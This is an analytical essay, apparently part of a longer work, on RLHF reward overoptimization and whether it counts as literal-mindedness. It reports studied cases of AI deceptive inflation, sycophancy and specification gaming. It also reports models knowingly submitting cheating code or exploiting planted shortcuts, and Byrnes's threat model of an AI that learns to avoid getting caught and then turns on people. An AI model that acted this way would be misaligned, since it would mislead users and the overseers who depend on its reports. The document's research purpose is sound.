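The policies of Wang and colleagues moved between 112 and 261 nats without a similar collapse in quality, probably because KL distance adds up over the length of an answer. For a summary of about 50 tokens, 250 nats is around 5 nats per token. The policies in the later experiment wrote several hundred tokens per answer, so they had moved less than 1 nat per token. A shift of that size still allows padding and invented facts, but much less broken English.

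### Raters who see only part of what happened

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters couldn't judge depth from the flat video, so they preferred the clips that looked right. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

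In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem mathematically and cite the robot hand as an early case. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A rater who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or botched the installation and hid the message.

Suppose a botched installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because hidden errors are harder to fix, while an untouched computer is worth 0. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance of a hidden error, and so values the run at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater then prefers a run with a hidden error to one with a visible error about 99% of the time, although the hidden error is worse.

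The rater in this example makes a sensible calculation with the information available. The 10% estimate was reasonable for an assistant that rarely hides errors, but training produces one that hides them all the time. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly about it, would give correct feedback on average.

They also prove that the resulting failures take one of two forms. For any policy, let V be its average true value, O the average amount by which raters overestimate it, and U the average amount by which they underestimate it. Its apparent value is then

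V + O − U.

With unlimited comparisons, and if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, RLHF favors the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy has a lower V than the truly best policy, it must have a higher O, a lower U, or both, because its apparent value is at least as high.

Lang and colleagues call the first of these "deceptive inflation", where the policy looks better because raters overestimate it more. The second is "overjustification", where the policy gives up some real value to correct an unflattering impression. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, used his childhood chores to illustrate both in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. His example of deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch. His example of overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working, when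 another route was shorter.

Filan objected that overjustification might be worthwhile, since people who worry about what an AI system is doing may want it to put effort into keeping them informed. That seems right for a system whose work is hard to check. The definition covers only the value of the task and leaves out the value of information that helps people build the next system.

Despite the name, deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Emmons said that the definition deliberately assumes nothing about an agent's mental processes, and covers a robot that finds by trial and error that some behavior gives people a falsely good impression. The definition can therefore apply to the robot hand even if it had no idea what a camera was.

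The proof covers an ideal case with one rater and unlimited comparisons, and the accompanying experiments are small. But people increasingly rate AI behavior they can't fully see or check. A chatbot's user doesn't see most of the web pages it reads, and a rater can't check everything a coding agent did in an hour. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't help, because the new labels lack the same information.

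### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. It often gets worse during training on human preferences, and raters may be part of the cause. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this held after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

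Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preference for answers that agree with a false belief carries over to the reward model. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with one that corrects the belief, they convert the probability p that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers the higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

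When a reward model averages the log-odds of raters' preferences, a few cases in which raters strongly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly enjoy it. Suppose raters prefer agreement with a false belief over correction 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the belief is dangerous. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction even though agreement wins most comparisons.

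To test public reward models for sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection amplified the reward models' preferences, making answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others as n grew.

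Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because they find agreeable answers more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. They propose this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

Some sycophancy comes from model error rather than from raters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the gold models that supplied the labels scored answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than answers that didn't. The proxies trained on those labels scored the two about equally, so they had failed to learn the penalty.

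Sycophancy also stayed about the same during that training, whereas fabrication changed a great deal. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which a behavior becomes more common only if the reward model scores it above the alternatives. If sycophancy doesn't affect the score, the policy stays about as sycophantic as it was, and if the reward model scores agreement higher, the policy becomes more sycophantic.

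The public reward models that scored agreement higher on 30% to 40% of prompts could have learned to do so from their raters, or could have failed to identify the true answer. Shapira and colleagues measured the models' scores but not the raters' choices. Telling these causes apart would require human judgments of the answer pairs the models scored.

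## Whether overoptimization counts as literal-mindedness

Padded answers, invented laws and summaries that end in "pls halp" all earned high scores without giving people what they wanted. These failures resemble those of the literal-minded machine in early forecasts. Whether they count as literal-mindedness depends on what the term means, and people who write about AI risk use the idea in at least three ways.

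### Three senses of literal-mindedness

Suppose a hotel manager wants clean rooms and asks for fewer complaints about dust. One cleaner thinks this means calming the guests down and spends the day chatting with them. This is misreading, because the cleaner misunderstands what the manager meant. Another cleaner understands the manager but gets a bonus for low complaint numbers, so throws away the comment cards. This is indifference, which means following the wording of a request despite knowing its intent.

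An AI system is structurally literal if an objective shapes its behavior exactly as computed and no step in training compares that behavior with what the makers meant. This can happen whether or not the system understands what they meant, and it doesn't require bad faith. Suppose that every month a hotel chain replaces the cleaners who get the most complaints. After a few years, many of the remaining cleaners will work in hotels where guests can't find the comment cards, even if no cleaner ever hid one. The chain chose whom to keep by counting complaints, and nobody checked whether the rooms were clean.

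The best-known definition in the field fits the structural sense. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), defines specification gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The definition compares the arm's behavior with what its designers specified and what they intended, and doesn't mention what the arm understood. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly.

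Formal work takes the same approach. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the term's various meanings, points out that nobody can diagnose reward hacking in this sense from the trained model alone, without knowing which reward it was trained on and which reward people wanted. Two identical models might both write padded answers, one because it learned to from a reward model that overrates length and the other because it learned to by imitating long-winded authors. Only the first is reward hacking, although both models understand the same things.

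In his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger answered people who thought a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand a wish. He agreed that it would understand, but pointed out that programmers have to write its goal before it is clever, and that they don't fully understand their own values. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he says this imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis" of the machine's actions long after the machine understands human values fully. Barnett stresses that this genie cares a great deal about the objective it received. It maximizes that objective exactly and is indifferent only to what the programmers meant by it.

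Bensinger's argument is about a machine whose own goal is to satisfy its specification to the letter. The Lego example requires much less, since an arm with no goals in any interesting sense could learn to flip a block.

Training with a reward model also involves two networks, the reward model and the policy. The reward model can be wrong about what people want because it learned the wrong lesson from their choices, but indifference would have to be in the policy, because only the policy acts.

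### The case for calling it literal

One can argue that overoptimization is literal-minded from three premises:

1. The reward model is the specification, because its score is what the training algorithm pushes up.
2. The letter of this specification is whatever score the network computes, for every possible output, including outputs that nobody had in mind.
3. Strong optimization moves the policy toward outputs where a high score and people's intent come apart.

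If all three are true, an overoptimized policy satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intent, which fits DeepMind's definition. Krakovna and colleagues accept this conclusion. They recommend learning a reward from human feedback when a task is hard to specify, but warn that agents can game a learned reward too, either because raters made mistakes or because the reward model generalizes poorly. In their example of a rater's mistake, the simulated hand hovered between the camera and the ball.

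### Is the reward model the specification?

In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers wanted good summaries, wrote detailed instructions for raters, collected the raters' choices, and trained a reward model on those choices. The researchers' goal, the instructions, the choices, and the reward model could each reasonably be called the specification. A summary that says a landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" satisfies only the reward model. It violates the instructions, and the raters would have rejected it.

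With a coded objective, fewer steps separate what people ask for from what the system does. Nobody asked for the word "postponees", but the researchers in the Lego example wrote the height of the bottom face into the objective themselves, so the arm did something they had, in a sense, asked for.

A defender of the premise can reply that the policy is trained only on the network's score, so the instructions and the raters' choices affect training only through that score. This is true, except that the KL penalty also affects training, and structural literalness requires nothing more.

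The defender also has precedent. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment and assumptions the designers never considered. Their examples include a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which was possible because of a bug in the simulator, not a rule anyone had written.

But a "literal specification" ordinarily means something that a person has expressed. The broad usage extends the term to simulator bugs and a network's unintended scores, so calling a behavior literal identifies what caused it but not whose words, if anyone's, it followed.

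### Does a network have a letter?

The reward in the Lego example is a rule. The researchers chose a bad rule, but the program applied it without error. If the bottom face of the flipped block was 3 centimeters up, the program returned 3.

A reward model's scores predict which answers raters will prefer. If one answer scores 3 points above another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 95% chance that a rater would pick it. If raters would in fact pick it 10% of the time, the prediction is wrong. A policy that produces such answers is exploiting that error, which hardly counts as taking the raters too literally.

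Different networks also make different false predictions. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, two proxies learned from the same gold models, yet the policies trained against them behaved very differently. If people's choices had set the letter of the objective, it should have been the same for both proxies.

However, the training algorithm doesn't treat the score as a prediction that might be false. It reinforces an output that scores 3 in the same way whether the score comes from a reward model or a height formula. For structural literalness, then, a network does have a letter, which is the function it computes. That function gives "pls halp" a score even though the score carries no information about the summary.

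The other two senses require a letter that someone could read. A policy can't knowingly follow the letter of a network with billions of weights, but it might learn a rough summary of the network, such as "long answers score well". Some reward models do little more than apply such a summary. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the WebGPT reward model with a one-line formula for length, the resulting policy did almost as well with simulated raters. A person can state the letter behind a padded answer in a few words, but nobody can state the one behind the "pls halp" summaries except by pointing to the network.

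### Mistaken raters and gibberish

Satisfying mistaken raters is more literal, in the ordinary sense, than producing gibberish. Raters preferred clips in which the robot hand seemed to hold the ball, and that is what they got. King Midas, the opening example used by Krakovna and colleagues, also got what he asked for rather than what he needed. But the overoptimized summaries were not what the raters had asked for.

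As a reward model predicts its raters more accurately, a larger share of its remaining failures are literal-minded, because it stops rewarding gibberish that raters would reject but still rewards outputs that fool them.

Following the letter of a request against its intent always involves giving people something they would reject if they saw it clearly. Midas would have changed his wish, and the raters of the robot hand would have changed their choice if they had seen the hand from the side. So the raters' false belief about what they were seeing doesn't make their case an exception, even though they never wished for an illusion.

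### Does optimization find the gap?

The evidence for the remaining premise is good. Gold scores fell under strong optimization in many studies, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that leaving some terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually doesn't produce such a proxy.

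But a policy doesn't always exploit an exploitable proxy. For instance, the gold score barely declined in the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues. Krakovna and colleagues say that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so the premise becomes more plausible as algorithms improve.

Optimization also favors any behavior that scores highly, whether or not it exploits a gap in the objective. The same process that flips a Lego block produced Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place both solutions on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. The two differ in whether people wanted the result, and the algorithm has no access to that.

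The case for "yes" therefore succeeds for structural literalness. It doesn't establish that any system misread its instructions or knowingly defied them.

### Byrnes's argument that the literal genie will return

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built on the brain's learning methods might behave, gives a more worrying argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects literal-genie failures to come "roaring back" in a later kind of AI. He recalls that researchers talked a great deal about specification gaming before ChatGPT, but many now treat it almost as a joke. They say that a language model asked to help make paperclips will help in a normal, human way, and Byrnes agrees about current language models.

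He argues that a language model first gets its abilities by learning to predict human text. This directly makes it behave like the people who wrote the text, with their habits and aims. Later training mostly selects among the patterns it already has.

He illustrates this with a partly made-up example, a model's chance of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On the logarithmic scale used for KL distance, training on text contributes about 108 nats, RLHF 2.3, and verifiable rewards 3.4. If the real numbers are anything like these, nearly all of the gain on this scale comes from imitating text.

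Byrnes expects future AI to learn more the way brains do, through reinforcement learning that builds its abilities from scratch. Such a system would watch people without being inclined to copy them. It would learn that a man who stands in a line gets ice cream, but would join the line only if it already wanted ice cream. Its desires would have to come from the reward function, which programmers write in a language like Python, and the code would shape those desires as written, even if the programmers meant something else.

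Byrnes then imagines someone who works on language models pointing out that RLHF has a reward function too, and that it is a classifier trained on examples of good and bad outputs, not readable code. Byrnes replies that RLHF puts only a "gentle thumb on the scale". It favors the more helpful of the patterns the model already has, and a KL penalty keeps the model from changing too much.

The critic asks why engineers couldn't use such a classifier as the reward for a brain-like system. Byrnes gives two reasons. First, a system that learns everything from reward needs strong optimization to do anything useful, and strong optimization finds strange outputs that the classifier scores too highly, as already happens with language models. Second, a classifier that scores behavior can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". He expects the system to learn the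 latter, and to turn on people once it can get away with it.

The critic can reasonably reply that when engineers optimize a language model too hard against a reward model, it "just starts printing 'bean bean bean bean bean…' or whatever". The model becomes less capable, so it isn't dangerous. The KL penalty makes the model both safer and more useful, so everyone will want to use the penalty. The critic then asks why the same pressure should make a brain-like system dangerous.

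Byrnes answers that a language model is already competent before RLHF begins, and too much RLHF destroys that competence, whereas a brain-like system would get its competence from reinforcement learning. More optimization would therefore make the brain-like system better at planning and at carrying out new plans. Given a badly designed reward, it would become a powerful agent with strange goals. A penalty that kept it close to its starting point would preserve no useful competence and would stop it from becoming intelligent.

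### How much of the argument holds

The remark that rewards are code matters less than it seems to. Byrnes thinks a learned classifier would also fail under strong optimization, so the danger comes from the optimization and the system's competence. He even expects a good reward function to look more like readable code than like a classifier, and guesses that people get their compassion from genetic instructions equivalent to a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. He thinks nobody yet knows what those lines should be.

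Both Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found that strong optimization defeats a learned reward, so he has good evidence for that claim. His claim about brain-like systems has no comparable support, because nobody has built such a system. If future AI continues to get most of its abilities from human text, much of his argument won't apply to it.

Byrnes acknowledges that the contrast is already becoming less sharp. He thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards selects for success by any means, and that language models will become more worrying as developers use more of it. Developers have since increased their use of it.

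The critic's reply fits the most extreme cases, such as the summarizer that ended up 250 nats from its starting point, but it fits the moderate ones badly. The robot arm of Luo and colleagues competently opened the wrong drawer. The policies of Wang, Du and colleagues wrote fluent accounts of laws that don't exist, which a user may well believe, even if the same user could ignore a page of the word "bean".

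These cases suggest a rule that neither speaker states. Overoptimization leads to harmless nonsense when a policy can raise its score without doing anything difficult, such as by repeating a phrase. When a high score takes skill, as in moving a drawer, the policy has to keep that skill to exploit the reward model's error. As developers train AI systems on longer and harder tasks, more exploits will probably require skill.

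### Assistants that aren't excessively literal

Many people think the question is already settled because of how language models behave. A user who asks an assistant for "a quick word about" a contract gets a short explanation rather than a one-word reply. Barnett's argument about GPT-4 relies on this kind of behavior.

This is strong evidence against misreading. Developers trained many of these assistants with reward models, so optimization for a learned reward can evidently be strong enough to make an assistant useful without making it literal about requests.

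But the observation is about how a finished assistant interprets a sentence, while structural literalness is about how training optimizes a score, so both can be true of the same system. An assistant may interpret a vague question well and then give an answer twice as long as is useful because its reward model overrated long answers. No one asked for a long answer, so a user who looks only for misunderstood requests won't notice the problem.

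### Seeking reward and being shaped by it

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward can shape a policy without the policy seeking reward, so overoptimization does not by itself show that a policy is pursuing a high score. The policy does whatever training strengthened. It need not choose actions because they will raise the score, and it may not represent the score at all.

A policy that pads its answers to get reward and one that pads them merely out of habit could look exactly alike during ordinary training. If engineers told them that a new reward model penalizes long answers, the reward-seeking policy would write shorter ones at once, while the other might keep padding until further training changed the habit. The reward seeker would also have a reason to edit the file that stores its score if it had access to it, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering.

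Turner thinks that people have almost always seen language models finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results into a program, rather than pursuing reward for its own sake. He cautions that a model's written reasoning can't settle the matter, because a model that writes "to get a higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI.

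This distinction limits what we can infer from structural literalness. Bensinger's genie pursues the letter of its objective and would keep doing so in new circumstances and with new powers. A policy trained on a faulty score has only the habits that the score happened to strengthen, and those habits may not amount to a plan for raising the score further. Byrnes similarly says that a system's desires needn't match its reward code, although he expects the mismatch to make things worse. Even without such a plan, a policy's bad habits can do harm, as the invented laws show.

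### Do models know that they are defeating the purpose?

Evidence of indifference would have to show that a model knew what people wanted and acted against it. Several 2026 studies looked for such knowledge, mostly in tasks that a program scored.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses. One weakness let the model match every expected answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete test program, not used in training, measured real success.

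The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests while failing nearly all of the complete ones.

At several points in training, the researchers showed the model the same set of cheating programs and recorded how it assessed them. At step 40, in 82% of cases it argued that the program was correct, and in 11% it acknowledged that the program was wrong. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. In one late example, the model wrote that its trick was "not solving the problem", then added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

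The exploit therefore began as something close to misreading and became something close to indifference, but the incomplete tests rewarded it the same way throughout. Structural literalness stayed constant while the model's understanding changed, which is the clearest available demonstration that it is separate from the other two senses.

When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests, the share of cheating programs fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. After they switched back, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Suppressing the internal activity associated with understanding the exploits lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected the model's coding, so this understanding probably contributed to the cheating.

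Two other studies tested models without training them further. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, records from the same source, such as a single device, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could look up each source's typical value instead of finding a pattern that would hold for new sources. Two language models judged that agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs.

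Another language model looked for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had counted as cheating. It found them in 88% to 100% of those runs for six of the seven agents. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47% of its 34 runs.

An agent can know it is taking a shortcut without thinking it is doing wrong, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its cheating runs. The instructions were to optimize the public score, so an agent might reasonably have thought the user wanted a lookup.

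A second version of the instructions removes most of this doubt, because it explicitly warned against such shortcuts. The cheating rate fell only from 60% to 54%, though GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38% and DeepSeek's rose somewhat. These agents violated even the letter of their instructions, so if they were being literal about anything, it was the score.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models play text games on a computer that also held either a solution file or buggy game code. In some reasoning traces, models acknowledged the rules before breaking them and dismissed legitimate ways to play. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, which is hard to attribute to chance. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. However, Roth and colleagues counted opening the solution file as cheating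 even though the standard instructions didn't prohibit opening other files. They acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model might trigger a bug by accident.

The models in all three studies exploited a program, a file or a flaw in the data, and none exploited a reward model. This matters because a capable model can work out what a test program will accept by reading it or inferring its rules, but it can't read a reward model in the same way. Beigi and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to evaluators that don't run code, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining exploitation of learned rewards and exploitation of tests into one rate.

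An experiment with a learned judge shows that a model needs little awareness to exploit one. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered trivia questions, and another language model judged the answers. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With a perfect judge, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time. The actual judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question.

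If a model is right with probability p, and the judge accepts every right answer and a share a of the wrong ones, answering earns p + (1 − p)a on average. For a model that is right 30% of the time and a judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers, that is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, well above the 0.5 for not answering. Once a exceeds one half, answering always earns more on average than not answering, even for a model that is certain to be wrong. Training strengthens guessing whether or not the model detects that the judge is lenient.

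### The three senses applied to the three kinds of error

In the table, misreading refers to the reward model and indifference to the policy.

| Kind of error | Misreading | Indifference | Structural literalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue in the training data, such as length | Yes. The reward model took length for quality. | Open. A policy may know that padding adds nothing, but the tests of awareness used coded checks. | Yes. People can often state the letter, for example "longer is better". |
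| An output unlike the training data, such as "pls halp" | Only loosely. The raters' choices said almost nothing about such outputs. | Doubtful. Nothing suggests that the summarizer knew what it was doing. | Yes, but the letter is just a number that the network computes. |
| A mistake by the raters, such as preferring the hovering robot hand | No. The reward model predicted their choices correctly. | Very unlikely for the hand. Possible for an assistant that knows the truth and tells raters what they believe. | Yes, and most clearly, because the letter is what the raters chose. |

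## Recognizing a good outcome and maximizing a score for it

A reward model that gives a high score to "pls halp" has made a mistake, but the network may still have learned a good deal about what makes a summary good. How much it learned matters for the more ambitious idea of defining an AI system's goal through a learned concept. Developers would train a network to recognize a good outcome, rather than write down what counts as one, and then use the network's output as the goal.

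An early essay on the blog Slate Star Codex explains the attraction of learning from examples. Nobody can give a watertight definition of "bird", but a child whose mother points at a sparrow and then at a raven soon gets the idea. Children learn morality in much the same way, from adults who call hitting bad and sharing good, so an AI system might learn it from examples too. The author considers the objection that such a system might decide that whatever makes people happy is good, and forcibly inject everyone with heroin. He replies that people don't generalize from their moral training that way, and admits he isn't sure why.

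### Three separate achievements

A goal defined through a learned concept can fail in more than one place, because it may call for three different achievements.

Robometer, the learned reward for the robot arm that had to open a drawer, was fairly good at classifying ordinary cases, meaning cases like those it was trained on.

It is harder for a reward model to score accurately when an algorithm searches for the highest-scoring cases, because the model has to be right about any case the search finds. Robometer could barely distinguish successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and training to maximize its scores made both more common.

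Getting a policy to act on its concept of a good outcome is a separate problem. The programming model that Beigi and colleagues trained could often detect that its programs didn't solve the problem, but it submitted them anyway.

A good outcome may not require all three. People act on concepts such as kindness without searching for whatever act their brains would rate as kindest. The Slate Star Codex essay similarly says that people can want sex without giving up everything else for it. If an AI system could act on a concept this way, it might never run an extreme search against its recognizer. But RLHF pushes a policy toward high scores, so the recognizer has to stay accurate under at least some search.

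### Faces and missing noses

Early writing on AI risk often warned about leaving one value out of a machine's goal. For example, a powerful machine whose goal included pleasant experiences but no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of a single experience. A programmer who tried to list everything people value would almost certainly forget something.

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, questioned the claim that human values are fragile in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She pointed out that human faces could also be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. If networks can learn something as intricate as a face without losing an important part, perhaps they can learn human values too.

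When someone asked MIRI's Nate Soares for his view, he replied, in part, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares meant the image that a network would score as more face-like than any other, not the typical faces that image generators produce. DeepDream, a 2015 program that alters a picture to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, is famous for nightmarish results. Soares implied that a search for the most face-like image would produce similarly nightmarish images.

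### Typical outputs and the highest score

In the online discussion that followed, Grace's defenders objected that nobody uses image generators this way. The faces she had linked to came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real photographs. One commenter reported that even the most probable point in the space such a generator samples from produces a normal face.

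A commenter who sided with Soares replied that the most probable output isn't the best one. The most probable essay is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated over and over. Getting an excellent essay requires a reliable judge of essays rather than typical examples. An AI system that makes plans also needs a reliable judge, since people want it to find better plans than the usual ones.

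Another commenter predicted that the faces would turn strange if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. The commenter hadn't tried this with faces, but Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar with frozen reward models in Atari games.

A better answer from Grace's defenders was that newer generators combine a model of what images usually look like with a recognizer that steers toward the desired content. A recognizer alone learns what separates faces from everything else, which isn't enough to draw a face. RLHF with a KL penalty has the same two parts, since the starting policy supplies typical outputs and the reward model steers toward the desired ones.

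The commenter on Soares's side agreed that this works for faces but said that it sacrifices quality to keep outputs typical. Faces are common in the training images, so staying close to those images sacrifices little quality. The commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce bad or nightmarish faces if a recognizer steered it toward them. Most good futures would also look strange to people today, so a system that stayed close to the familiar might never reach them.

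Under a KL penalty, the best policy is π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), so an unlikely output needs a higher score to compensate. Suppose a brilliant plan is a trillion times less likely than an ordinary one under π0. To become equally likely under π, it needs a score that is higher by λ·ln(10¹²), or about 27.6λ. That is nearly 28 points at λ = 1, but only 1.4 points at λ = 0.05. Lowering λ therefore makes brilliant plans reachable, but it does the same for a terrible plan that is equally rare and scores equally high. Because the penalty is the same for equally rare plans, only a difference in score can make the brilliant plan more likely than the terrible one.

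People can also judge a picture of a face almost perfectly at a glance, while a plan can look excellent and turn out badly. An error rate of one in a million is harmless when generating faces, but a single bad decision could be catastrophic if the system making it had enough power. So Grace's analogy doesn't show that a learned score for human values would be safe to maximize. Her narrower claim, that networks can learn complicated concepts without dropping an essential part, has held up well.

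### One faulty score at different strengths

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) illustrates a faulty score with an example small enough to work out by hand. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways. It gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the third, rare answer is the worst.

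The reward model's score mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, something that earned approval in the training data but has nothing to do with quality:

score = 0.6 × acceptability + 0.4 × spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

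This score would pass most ordinary tests. Its correlation with true acceptability is about 0.88 over the answers the model gives before training. But it overrates the rare bad answer, scoring it 0.16 higher than the middling answer and 0.02 higher than the best one.

Gans works out average acceptability before training, which is 0.743, and in the limit of extreme optimization, where it is 0.4. Applying the formula for the best policy to his numbers fills in the values between:

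| λ | Best answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At λ = 1, it hardly changes the policy. At λ = 0.05, it works as its developers wanted, because the large, correct gap between the best and middling answers affects the policy strongly, while the tiny, false gap between the bad answer and the best one has little effect. Once λ falls below about 0.006, the bad answer becomes the most likely. The average score rises steadily down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

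Gans recommends that developers whose priorities may change leave the language model unchanged and select among its answers afterward, if they have the resources. This lets them adjust to new priorities, but it doesn't protect them from a faulty score. In his example, choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers gives an average acceptability of 0.84. Choosing from 100 lowers the average to 0.47, because the bad answer appears in 87% of such batches and always gets the highest score.

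### The penalty as a way of weighing evidence

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that RLHF with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference than as ordinary reinforcement learning. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. The formula for the best policy has the same form, with the starting policy π0 as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the fit to the evidence.

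In the three-answer example, the prior odds are 24.5 to 1 in favor of the best answer over the bad one. The reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 0.02 higher, which counts as evidence for it and multiplies its odds by exp(0.02/λ). At λ = 0.05, that factor is only about 1.5, so the best answer stays ahead by about 16 to 1. At λ = 0.005, the factor is about 55, which puts the bad answer ahead by 2.2 to 1.

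So λ sets how much weight training gives to the reward model's scores, and overoptimization amounts to giving unreliable scores too much weight. On this view, the KL penalty both limits optimization and preserves what the policy has learned from a huge amount of human text about which answers are sensible. This also helps explain why the gentle optimization that Byrnes describes works as well as it does.

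The comparison with inference has limits. A Bayesian would choose λ to match how reliable the reward model is, while developers mostly choose it by trying several values. The reward model may also be very reliable on ordinary answers and very unreliable on strange ones, but one value of λ applies to both. The prior also includes the starting policy's mistakes.

### Inputs built to fool a network

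Researchers have studied the gap between ordinary cases and searched-for cases most closely in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a network gets it badly wrong, although a person sees nothing unusual. A 2024 essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why such inputs are easy to make. Training calculates how to adjust each of a network's weights to reduce its errors. The same calculation, applied to an image's pixels, shows how to adjust each one to increase the errors.

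Each change can be tiny because there are so many pixels. A color image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers. A simple recognizer might multiply each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. Moving every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction would then shift the total by about 15, though nobody could see the difference.

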